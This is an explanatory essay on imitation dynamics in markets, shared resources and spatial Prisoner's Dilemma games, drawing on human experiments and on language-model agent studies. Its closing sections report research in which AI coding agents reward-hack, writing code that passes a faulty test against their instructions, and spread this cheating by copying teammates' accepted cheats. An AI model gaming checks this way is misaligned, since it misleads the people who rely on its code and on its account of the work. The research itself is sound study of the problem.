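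Suppose all four firms copy and produce 18 each, and then one switches to best response by mistake. It cuts its output to 12 and earns 216. The price rises, so the three copiers earn 270 each. They earn more in that round, but their average includes earlier rounds at 162. With two such earlier rounds, their average is 198. The best responder's average is 216, so the other firms may switch to best response too.

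The copiers escape because they compare payoffs from different periods. If they had compared payoffs within the round, they would have kept producing 18. But long averages partly reflect how badly everyone did when everyone copied. Firms can also move from best response to copying. If all firms use best response and one switches to copying by mistake, it keeps producing 15 and earns the same as the rest. The others may then adopt copying because both rules earn the same.

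If firms make both kinds of mistake equally often, the long-run outcomes also include many in which all firms copy and produce the same amount. In the four-firm example, this amount can be anything from 0 to 60, including 10, which gives the highest total profit. The theorem doesn't establish how much time the firms would spend at each.

Ding and colleagues extend the main result to commons games. For the ten users, this means they might all copy and earn nothing, or all use best response and earn 0.33. Users who can change rules can avoid the worst outcome, but they still don't reach full restraint when mistakes about rules are rarer.

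### Copying a rival or someone in another group

The firms in Vega-Redondo's model copy their direct rivals. A firm could instead copy a firm that sells in a different town, or a fisher could copy someone who fishes a different lake.

Suppose two identical lakes each have ten users at the selfish equilibrium, and one user on the first lake increases its catch to 2. That user earns 0.327, but the damage to the lake lowers the other users' payoffs to 0.298, so they would copy the larger catch. The damage doesn't affect users on the second lake, who still earn 0.331 and have no reason to copy it.

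The comparison between lakes can also help a ruined lake recover. If everyone on both lakes takes 2 and one user cuts back to 1, that user earns 0.1. The others on the same lake earn 0.2 and have no reason to copy the change, but users on the other lake earn nothing, so they would copy it.

Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003), in *Imitation*, proved that this difference changes the long-run outcome. For a broad class of imitation rules, players who see only their rivals reach the competitive outcome, while players who see only people in the same role in other groups reach the Nash equilibrium. When players see both, outcomes between the two are also possible. In their analysis, whom players copy matters more than the exact copying rule.

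An experiment tested this with 162 participants, who played in groups of three for 60 rounds, with new partners each round. They could choose from five outputs, ranging from 20 to 40, and the three benchmarks were again 20, 30 and 40. In the simulations, 80% of the time players copied the best choice they saw, and otherwise they chose at random.

| Whose results players saw | Average output in simulations | Average output of participants |
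|---|---|---|
| Same role in other groups | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| Both | 33.6 | 31.7 |
| Rivals in their own group | 37.7 | 33.0 |

The order was as predicted, and the differences were statistically significant. But seeing rivals raised output much less than pure copying would have. Participants followed the copy-the-best rule in 59% of decisions when they saw rivals and in 48% when they saw people in other groups, compared with 35% for random choices. About one in ten participants followed it more than 80% of the time. Participants were more likely to copy when the gap in payoffs was larger.

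Participants copied rivals more readily than they copied players in the same role, although copying rivals reduced their earnings more. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler could not explain this preference. A player in the same role offers better evidence about what an action would earn, especially since participants didn't know that all roles had the same payoffs.

### Do people keep copying?

Bosch-Domènech and Vriend expected people to copy more when a market was harder to understand. They ran seven sessions of 18 participants each, in markets of two or three firms that lasted 22 rounds. In the easy version, participants had a table of profits and as much time as they liked. In the two harder versions, they had one minute and confusing or incomplete information about prices, while the screen highlighted the output of the most successful firm.

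| Average output in the last two rounds | Easy | Hard | Hardest | Nash equilibrium | Competitive outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 18.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 | 20 | 30 |
| Three firms | 23.7 | 24.3 | 26.4 | 22 | 30 |

Output rose somewhat when the market was harder to understand, but it stayed well below the competitive level and showed no trend towards it. Imitation also described individual choices poorly. In all six versions, assuming that participants would repeat their last choice predicted their output better than assuming that they would copy the most successful firm. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend attribute the higher output mainly to disorientation, because participants in the harder versions chose the best response much less often.

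A further session supports the relative-payoff explanation. Participants played the easy version of the market in pairs, and only the higher earner in each pair was paid each round. Although they understood the market well, every participant chose the competitive output of 30 in the last two rounds, which was the least profitable of the three benchmarks.

Participants in this study knew more about the market than those who chose without knowing how payoffs worked, which may explain why they copied less. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) found that even people who start with very little information eventually stop copying. Its 72 participants played 1,200 four-second rounds and changed partners after every 400. They saw everyone's output and profit but not how profit was calculated.

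| | Two firms: output | Two firms: profit | Three firms: output | Three firms: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total profit | 0.1 | 69 | 0.1 | 49 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3 | 40 | 2.67 | 23.3 |
| Competitive outcome | 6 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Median, rounds 1 to 50 | 4.54 | 23.7 | 3.46 | 16.5 |
| Median, rounds 801 to 1,200 | 0.28 | 68.5 | 2.08 | 26.7 |

In the first 50 rounds, participants produced more than in the Nash equilibrium, as in earlier experiments of similar length. Output then gradually fell below the Nash level. By the last 400 rounds, pairs were earning almost the highest possible total profit. Groups of three improved much more slowly and varied more, but they also ended up earning more than the Nash profit.

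Friedman and colleagues found no sign that participants had learned to calculate a best response. At first they tended to copy the most profitable player. Later they moved towards the average output of the others, regardless of how profitable it was. To some extent they also kept changing their output in the same direction after their profit rose, and reversed direction after it fell.

This combination would also help users of a commons. If everyone matches everyone else, they all take the same amount x and each earns x(2 − x). Starting from x = 2, a joint reduction raises everyone's payoff until x reaches 1. Someone who takes more gains only briefly, because the others soon match the increase. Like players under the aspiration rule, these participants escaped a bad outcome partly by judging their own payoffs, but they compared each payoff with their previous one instead of a fixed level.

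The recovery may depend on small groups. Recovery was much harder for three firms than for two, and a user who cuts back in a group of ten needs nine others to do the same. Cooperation among the pairs also tended to collapse in the last few rounds before they changed partners.

Experiments suggest that information about individuals can also worsen overuse of a shared resource. In *Subject-specific performance information can worsen the tragedy of the commons*, Villena and Zecchetto (2011) compared users who knew only their own payoff and the group's total effort with users who also saw each person's effort and payoff.

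*Public disclosure of players' conduct and Common Resources Harvesting* reports an experiment in a Nairobi slum in which restraint likewise declined over time when players could see one another's conduct. Those who had taken less than average reacted more strongly when they also saw individual payoffs, and those who had taken more didn't cut back enough to compensate. This is consistent with copying successful users, but people may also have stopped holding back because they resented those who took more.

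### When each part of the resource has its own users

In the commons of ten, restrained users bear the same damage as everyone else, so they gain nothing by clustering. Ali's model changes this by spreading the resource over a square grid. Each player shares the yield around it with its eight neighbours, so its return depends only on what those nine players take. Each takes an amount between 1 and 2 and copies the highest earner among the nine. A small fraction of players switch to a random amount in each round.

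Greedy players ended up in the minority. About 71% of players settled at moderate restraint, and about 25% took between 1.7 and 1.9. The moderate players formed compact colonies, with thin lines of greedy players between them. Players who took only 1, the amount that would be best for everyone, died out.

When more than about one player in 2,000 switched at random each round, nearly all the moderate players took 18/13, or about 1.38. This number comes from what happens at the corners of a group of greedy players. Suppose everyone takes the same amount and one player then takes 2. Its eight neighbours copy it, forming a square of nine greedy players. The square grows if its corner players earn more than restrained players whose neighbours are all restrained.

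| Everyone else takes | Restrained player with restrained neighbours earns | Lone greedy player earns | Greedy player at the corner of the square earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.78 | 1.11 |
| 1.38 | 0.85 | 1.09 | 0.68 |

If the others take 1, the corner players earn 1.11 and greed continues to spread. The corner players earn only 0.68 if the others take 1.38, because players who already take more than 1 leave less for a greedy neighbour to exploit. The corner players then see restrained players who earned more, and switch back.

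The main danger to very restrained players comes from players who take only slightly more, because they do well beside the restrained players without lowering the yield much. Ali shows that 1.38 is the smallest amount players can take without a greedier group being able to displace them at an edge, a corner or a step in the border. When random switches were rarer, colonies that took as little as 1.29 also survived, because greedy players at their corners protected them from players who took slightly more than the colonies did.

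Players on the grid do much better than players sharing a single commons. They took about 1.5 on average, so their average payoff must have been roughly three-quarters of the maximum. If they used best response instead, each would take 1.8 and earn 0.36 in equilibrium. Copying does worse than best response when everyone shares one resource, but it does better here because clustering protects restrained players, as it protects cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid.

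For this to work, both the resource and the copying must be local. If players copy only their neighbours but all draw on one resource, a user who takes 2 always earns twice as much as a neighbour who takes 1. Restrained users inside a cluster earn no more than those at its edge, so they can't protect the cluster. Greed then spreads one neighbourhood at a time and destroys the resource. If instead the resource is local but everyone sees everyone's payoff, one greedy player earning 1.78 among players who take 1 is enough to make the whole population copy it.

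### When the resource shrinks and recovers

In Ali's model, yield depends only on what players take in the current round, so a ruined area recovers as soon as its users cut back. Real stocks recover more slowly, and people's incentives may change in the meantime.

Lin and Weitz (2019), in *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons*, model a resource with a level n between 0 (depleted) and 1 (full). Cooperators restore the resource and defectors degrade it, and in the simulations it grows when more than a third of players cooperate and shrinks when fewer do. When the resource is full, players face the standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. As it shrinks, the payoffs move gradually towards a different set, which Lin and Weitz varied.

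If cooperation pays better once the resource is depleted, the population can cycle between cooperation and defection. Defectors spread while the resource is plentiful and deplete it. Cooperators then spread and restore it, which makes defection profitable again. Lin and Weitz call this an oscillatory tragedy of the commons. In a well-mixed population of unlimited size, the swings can continue forever, becoming more and more extreme. In a finite population, one of the two types eventually dies out by chance.

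They also simulated the game on a 100 × 100 grid. In this model, a randomly chosen player meets a random neighbour and reproduces at a rate equal to its payoff. Higher earners therefore spread faster on average, but players don't copy the highest earner.

Fixed neighbours helped prevent depletion if a player did best by matching its partner's action when the resource was low, as in the stag hunt. They made depletion harder to avoid if a player did best by doing the opposite of its partner at that point, as in the snowdrift game. Roca and colleagues found a similar contrast between these games under looser copying rules with fixed payoffs.

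The resource's movement across the grid also mattered. In simulations with stag-hunt payoffs at low resource levels, Lin and Weitz compared three cases:

- **The resource stays where it is.** Cooperators spread outwards in a wave and leave a restored area behind them, which defectors then invade.
- **It spreads slowly.** Small groups of cooperators move around with a patch of resource close by, while defectors follow them.
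- **It spreads instantly.** Cooperators form one large cluster that grows and shrinks by increasing amounts until they die out.

In the simulations with finite populations, lasting oscillations appeared only when the resource spread instantly. With instant spread, a cluster of cooperators has no better supply than the defectors around it, even though its members still interact mainly with each other. Local restraint should therefore protect a forest or a shellfish bed, where most of the benefit stays near those who hold back, better than it protects fish that swim freely between users.

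## Experiments with people and with AI agents

Simulated players copy their most successful neighbour because the modeller programs them to. People and AI agents may revise their actions in some other way, so experiments can test whether they copy the highest earner and whether a group earns less when its members see one another's payoffs. Either could happen without the other. People might copy too rarely to change the group's total much, or they might lower it without copying anyone, by defecting out of resentment when they see a defector prosper.

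### Three explanations for one switch

Suppose a cooperator on a grid with z = 4 has two cooperating neighbours, and the payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The cooperator earns 6. A defector next door, who also has two cooperating neighbours, earns 10, so the cooperator switches to defecting in the next round.

The player may have copied the defector because the defector did well. Or the player may have defected in an earlier round, earned more than 6, and learned from that payoff. The player may also be a conditional cooperator, someone who cooperates as long as enough others do, and may have decided that two out of four was too few.

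All three habits can gradually reduce cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so researchers can't distinguish them by a falling share of cooperators, but they can by hiding information from players. Players who can't see their neighbours' payoffs can't copy success, but they can still respond to their own payoffs and to what their neighbours did. If they can't see their neighbours' actions either, they can learn only from their own payoffs.

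### Sixteen students on a grid

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues had 400 biology students play a spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, in units of ten euro cents. The students played in 25 groups of 16, with each group on a four-by-four grid whose opposite edges were joined. In 15 groups, students kept the same four neighbours for 25 rounds, while in the other ten the computer moved everyone to a new position each round.

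If the students had copied their most successful neighbour, fixed neighbours should have helped them cooperate, because a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns 12, while a defector at a straight border with cooperators earns 7. But cooperation started at 70.0% with fixed neighbours and 70.6% with changing ones, the rates did not differ significantly later on, and stable clusters of cooperators never formed.

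At first, 62% of choices agreed with the copy-the-best rule, but this overstates how often players copied, because a player who chooses at random between the two available actions agrees with the rule half the time. Traulsen and colleagues therefore treated the 38% of choices that disagreed as half of all the random ones, and estimated that 76% of the early choices were random and 24% were imitation.

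Disagreement with the rule shrank by about 4% per round. The fitted curve puts it at roughly 15% by the last round, which would mean that 70% of choices were imitation by then. Some of this rise in imitation may only reflect how common defection had become. A defector surrounded by four defectors matches the copy-the-best rule by continuing to defect, and 1,400 of the 5,760 decisions were such cases.

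Even there, a quarter of the defectors switched to cooperation, although they had no cooperator to copy. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 28% of the time, though there were only 45 such cases. Clusters would be very fragile at this rate. If a cooperator and its four neighbours each had a 28% chance of defecting, all five would still be cooperating a round later only about 19% of the time.

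Players were more likely to switch actions when the best neighbour using the other action had earned more, though defectors were more reluctant to switch than cooperators. Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who either copied the best neighbour or chose at random, at the rates measured in the experiment. The simulation matched the decline in cooperation, and keeping neighbours fixed made almost no difference in the simulation. This suggests that people copy success, but far too erratically for clusters to protect cooperators.

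Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed the individual decisions of the same 400 players. They concluded that players revised their actions in much the same way whether or not their neighbours changed, and that this way of revising does not promote cooperation on networks. They found borderline evidence for imitation.

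### Larger networks

A grid of 16 is much smaller than those in simulations. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) tested the copy-the-best rule directly with 169 people on a 13 × 13 grid. About 70% of choices agreed with the rule, but chance could produce about that much agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that players defect 80% of the time whatever they see, and that their highest-earning neighbour also defects 80% of the time. The two actions will then agree in 68% of cases without any copying.

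Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran two still larger experiments in 2012. In one, 625 people played a weak Prisoner's Dilemma on a 25 × 25 grid with four neighbours each. In the other, a similar number played on a network where some people, the hubs, had many more neighbours than others. According to *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), which reanalysed the data, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% in both. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that hubs help cooperation, which relies on players being influenced by a hub's high payoff.

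The players seemed to respond to what their neighbours did and to pay little or no attention to how much those neighbours earned. Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. Someone who cooperated in the last round is more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours also cooperated. Players who defected tend to keep defecting, and their neighbours' behaviour affects them much less.

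*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) worked out how much a population would cooperate if it mixed such players with some who always cooperate and some who always defect. The level of cooperation was the same in a well-mixed population as on very different networks. So the results on the two large networks are consistent with each other, provided that people ignore their neighbours' payoffs.

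A good fit is weak evidence for any single account, though. The 2016 reanalysis fits the same experiments with a model in which players balance selfishness against a wish to follow the group's norm. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) proposes learning as the explanation instead. A player who repeats whatever paid well can look like a conditional cooperator, because cooperators earn more when more of their neighbours cooperate.

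### Hiding the neighbours' earnings

Everyone in Traulsen's experiment could compare payoffs, so the results can't isolate the effect of that comparison. An earlier experiment by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel showed some participants each neighbour's payoff and others only the average for cooperators and for defectors. The two groups behaved alike, but even participants who saw only the averages could tell which action was earning more.

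Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, had 144 people, mostly students in Brussels, play 50 rounds on four-by-four grids with T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. In five sessions, with 80 people, the screen showed what each neighbour had done and earned. In the other four, with 64 people, it showed only what each neighbour had done.

Cooperation began at about 50% in both versions and fell to around 30% within ten rounds. Neither the spread of cooperation across participants nor the spread of earnings differed significantly. Differences appeared when Grujić and Lenaerts looked at single decisions. Their statistical model implies roughly these chances that a player would change action, depending on how much more the neighbours had earned:

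| Neighbours' lead in payoff | Neighbours' payoffs hidden | Neighbours' payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 36% | 44% |
| 20 | 42% | 60% |

The behaviour in the last column looks like copying, and the effect grew with the payoff gap, as it did in the market experiments. The behaviour in the middle column can't be copying, because those players did not know what their neighbours had earned. But they knew their own payoff, and a player whose neighbours are far ahead has usually done badly. So perhaps a third to a half of the response to large gaps comes from dissatisfaction with one's own result. Grujić and Lenaerts add that seeing a large gap may also provoke an emotional reaction unrelated to imitation.

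Their figures also allow an estimate of what the group lost. Another of their models predicts the chance of cooperating from three things: whether the player cooperated last time, how many neighbours did, and whether the screen showed payoffs. If n is the number of cooperating neighbours, the chance when payoffs are hidden is about

0.215 + 0.027n + 0.352 (if the player cooperated last time).

Players have 4ρ cooperating neighbours on average, where ρ is the share of cooperators. When ρ stops changing, ρ = 0.215 + 0.110ρ + 0.352ρ with payoffs hidden. Showing payoffs subtracts 0.038 from the right-hand side. This gives 40% cooperation with payoffs hidden and 33% with payoffs shown. In this game T + S equals R + P, so the average payoff is 4 + 16ρ however the cooperators are arranged. Players earn about 10.4 points per round with payoffs hidden and 9.3 with payoffs shown, about 11% less.

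This estimate is less certain than it looks from the statistics, because the models treat all decisions as independent, although each person made 50 of them and influenced 15 others. With only nine groups, a real difference of 11% could easily fail to show up in the totals, but a few unusual groups could also produce a false one.

The same equation shows why the arrangement of neighbours matters so little for conditional cooperators. A cooperator raises each neighbour's chance of cooperating by the same amount, wherever those neighbours are, so if everyone has four neighbours, the average level of cooperation is the same in any network. Arrangement matters more when players copy their most successful neighbour, because one high earner in the right place can keep a whole cluster cooperating.

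Grujić and Lenaerts chose payoffs that should favour cooperation. A cooperator lost 1 point for each neighbour, and that neighbour gained 5. Earlier work had suggested that cooperation does well on a fixed network if the ratio of points given to points lost exceeds the number of neighbours. They expected 45% to 60% cooperation but observed 30% to 40%. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators in both versions, as one would expect if clusters never formed.

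### People who choose to look at success

To find out what people want to know, van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015), in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, let participants buy information about their group before each choice. Participants could buy up to four items for a small fee each, and each item showed one person's last decision or last payoff.

In almost 87% of requests, participants asked either what all four other members had done, or what two of them had done and earned. Most people had a clear preference. Of the 145 who asked for something in each of three games, 69 looked mainly at decisions every time and 23 mainly at success every time.

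A month later, 160 of the original 200 participants returned. Van den Berg and colleagues put them into groups of five: 16 groups of people who looked at what the majority did, eight of people who looked at success, and eight mixed groups. In a 20-round social dilemma, the groups that looked at success cooperated and earned significantly less than the groups that looked at the majority. The mixed groups cooperated at a rate in between.

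The sorting was not random, so the groups might have differed in other ways, such as how competitive their members were. But before anyone had seen any information, people who looked at success cooperated 35% of the time and people who looked at the majority 36% of the time, and the gap between the groups appeared only afterwards.

The individual decisions look like copying. Participants were likely to switch actions after seeing that others had earned much more with the opposite one, but tended to keep their current action if the difference was small. Cooperators and defectors responded about equally strongly to the difference in earnings.

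Among people who looked at the majority, those who had cooperated were more likely to continue if more of the others had cooperated. Those who had defected went back to cooperation 35% of the time, however many cooperators they saw. This is close to the moody pattern on the large networks. Participants who bought no information returned to cooperation only 16% of the time after defecting, so the groups may have differed partly because looking at the majority raised cooperation, and not only because looking at success lowered it.

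Van den Berg and colleagues simulated groups with simplified versions of these responses and reproduced the difference in cooperation. The simulated players, like the real ones, asked for information on only 36% of occasions, so even occasional copying was enough to change how much the groups cooperated.

Experimenters have also controlled what players see in public goods games. In these experiments, information about other players never raised cooperation and usually lowered it. Cooperation was lowest when people could observe how successful players behaved. It declined because people preferred copying successful players, who cooperated less, to copying common behaviour.

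Both results come from groups in which everyone plays with everyone. A public goods group shares its pot equally, so whoever contributes least earns most, and anyone who copies the highest earner contributes the same or less. (Van den Berg and colleagues added random noise to payoffs, so a cooperator could occasionally come out ahead.) In theory, too, copying the best destroys cooperation in a fully connected population. These experiments are good evidence that people behave enough like copiers for cooperation to decline, but they can't show whether clusters would have prevented the decline.

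Other experiments have found weaker effects. *Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour* reports an online experiment in which participants' contributions were more consistent with copying successful people than with copying the majority or people with prestige. Cooperation was somewhat lower when participants saw how much their peers cooperated. But a simulation suggested that people's general tendency to cooperate explained more of their behaviour than copying did.

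In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, some participants learned what most earlier players had done, and others learned what the single most successful player had done. Learning that others had been altruistic made people slightly more altruistic, with no detectable difference between the majority's example and the highest earner's. This counts against the idea that people are especially inclined to copy successful players, although participants saw the examples only as background to their own choice and did not compete with those players.

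### Learning from one's own payoff

In public goods games, contributions typically start high and then fall. Many economists have attributed this to conditional cooperators, who stop contributing when others fail to match them. A rival view is that many participants misunderstand the game at first and gradually learn that contributing costs them money.

*The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* tested whether people can learn which choice earns them most without cues from others. Some participants played with computerised partners that chose at random. They still moved towards the choice that earned them most, even in groups of 12 and when each unit contributed returned 0.8 units to the contributor, a net loss of only 0.2 units.

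If people learn from their own payoffs, they should learn faster when contributing costs more. Someone who contributes 20 units loses 4 if each unit returns 0.8, and loses 12 if each returns 0.4. The larger loss is easier to notice among the changes in payoff that other players cause. Burton-Chellew and West (2021) compared 237 public goods games and found that contributions did fall faster when players had more influence over their own payoffs. They concluded that people in general learn to help themselves and are not altruistically motivated to help others.

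Comparing published games can't rule out the effects of other differences between them, so Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two kinds of information in a single experiment with 616 participants in Switzerland. Showing people their own payoffs drove the decline in contributions, while showing them their groupmates' contributions had a negligible effect.

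This counts against conditional cooperation, since conditional cooperators need to know what others contributed. It also counts, less directly, against copying. The person who gives least in such a game always earns most, so participants who wanted to copy the highest earner could have identified that person from the contributions alone. Perhaps they didn't make the inference, and would have copied if they had seen the payoffs.

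In these groups, learning from one's own payoff leads to the same outcome as copying, because contributing less always raises a player's own earnings. Hiding other people's payoffs would therefore at best slow the decline in contributions. A group of good learners would still end up cooperating little, as best responders do.

### Language models that inherit successful strategies

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also play these games. *When groups attract* asked several of them which imitation rule they preferred, but stated preferences predict behaviour poorly. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had models play for several generations and passed the strategies of the best performers on to the next generation.

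Each generation had 12 agents, all running on the same model and starting with 10 units each. In every round the agents met in pairs. One agent, the donor, could give away any amount, and the other received twice that amount. Donors and recipients swapped roles each round and never met the same partner again. If everyone always gave everything, the average agent would have 30,720 units after 12 rounds.

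If an agent with 100 units gives away 50, the pair gains 50 units overall, but the agent ends the round with 50 instead of 100. Giving can benefit the donor only if later donors reward it. Donors therefore saw the share of units their partner had given away in the previous round, the share that partner's own recipient had given away in the round before that, and so on for up to three steps.

After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Vallinder and Hughes showed six new agents the survivors' strategies and scores, and told each to modify those strategies to create its own. They repeated this for ten generations, in five runs for each of three then-current models.

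Average wealth rose over the generations with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though only three of the five runs succeeded. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little lasting improvement, and some promising runs collapsed. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, wealth fell in all five runs, though the absolute changes were tiny.

So passing on the strategies of the highest earners can raise or lower what a population earns, and much depends on who those earners are. In six generations of the best run with Claude, the survivors had been more generous than the agents who dropped out. This happened in only two generations of the best run with GPT-4o. Claude's strategies cut donations to partners who had given little, so generous agents tended to receive more.

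The starting point also seemed to matter, as it does for copiers on a ring. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful Claude runs, and 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there is a threshold of initial cooperation, but five runs are too few to establish one.

Giving agents the option to pay to reduce a partner's wealth helped Claude somewhat and hurt Gemini. Gemini's agents used the option in 14% of encounters, and Claude's used it in 0.06%.

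The design allowed only the richest half of the agents to pass anything on, so the experiment does not show that language models choose to copy the highest earner. New agents also did not exactly follow what they read. Those running on Claude were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and those running on GPT-4o were often less generous. To separate this drift from the effect of selecting the richest, the experiment would need a version that picked survivors at random.

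### Cheating among AI agents

By 2026, companies were using teams of AI agents for work, and researchers had begun to study how conformity, collusion and misconduct spread within them. In these teams, an agent often reads its teammates' work before submitting its own. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether agents pick up cheating this way. Most ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

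Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, so that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade special treatment of the tests and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. An honest agent could either submit correct code, which would fail, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

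Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams of 4 and 16, a shared file listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it accepted if it had passed the tests. Once an accepted cheat appeared there, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single example did most of the damage:

| Model | No accepted cheat in view | One | Three |
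|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The ranking of models may depend on the setting. Vaid notes that another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

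Agents sometimes cheated without an example, as the 44% in the first row shows. The cause seems to have been a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents that had an empty team file but not that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

Seeing a cheat accepted could also make agents more likely to cheat on a later problem. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem where the file was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty file both times. When new agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated.

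### Seeing a cheat accepted and comparing payoffs

An accepted cheat resembles a high-earning defector because it succeeds where honest work fails, but the agents' behaviour differs from the copy-the-best rule in several ways.

The file showed code and a label but no earnings. If acceptance counts as a payoff, a rejected cheat should attract no copiers, because honest code fails too and so has the same payoff. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats went on to cheat. In another, cheating fell only from 96% to 68% when agents read a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

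The label may have worked as permission. Agents often gave a teammate's acceptance as their reason for cheating, and acceptance raised cheating well above the level that followed a rejection. Vaid also measured the internal signal that appears when a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, is told that cheating is allowed. On a scale where 0 means working alone and 1 means having explicit permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this difference is suggestive at most.

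Agents could also learn how to cheat from the code. An agent facing a faulty test may not have thought of a way around it, whereas players in a Prisoner's Dilemma already know how to defect and learn only that defecting raises their score. The agents could run the visible tests themselves, so they could find out that a cheat worked even if it was marked as rejected in the file.

Cheating also harms different people than defection does. A defector takes payoff from its neighbours, while an agent that cheats leaves its teammates' results unchanged and harms whoever relies on the code. Vaid measured how far cheating spread but had no equivalent of total payoff, so these experiments can't show a tragedy of the commons.

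### Networks of 256 agents

The largest of Vaid's experiments comes closest to a spatial game. In each of 12 networks, 256 agents worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the previous code of six neighbours. Some networks were grids in which an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other. In the rest, Vaid shuffled the links at random. Each network had one agent planted to cheat in every round and 64 planted to always submit honest code, while the other 191 were free to choose. No submission was labelled as accepted.

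On the first of two problems, 11% of the free agents cheated in the round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Most of those cheating neighbours were also free agents, so the comparison is not randomised, and some of the gap may reflect differences between networks or rounds. On the second problem, no free agent cheated in 3,055 submissions, although a planted cheater was again present. It is unclear why the results of the two problems differed so much.

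When the planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12%, compared with 30% without warnings. In the smaller teams, warnings worked better if they came before the file marked a cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted.

Cheating reached 34% of agents on the random networks and 26% on the grids, but the difference is too small to confirm with 12 networks. Cooperators on a grid can protect one another by clustering, but honest agents can't, because correct code fails the faulty test however many neighbours are honest. Seeing honest teammates fail may even encourage agents to cheat. In a separate experiment with teams of seven, no agents cheated when the file was empty, but 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail.
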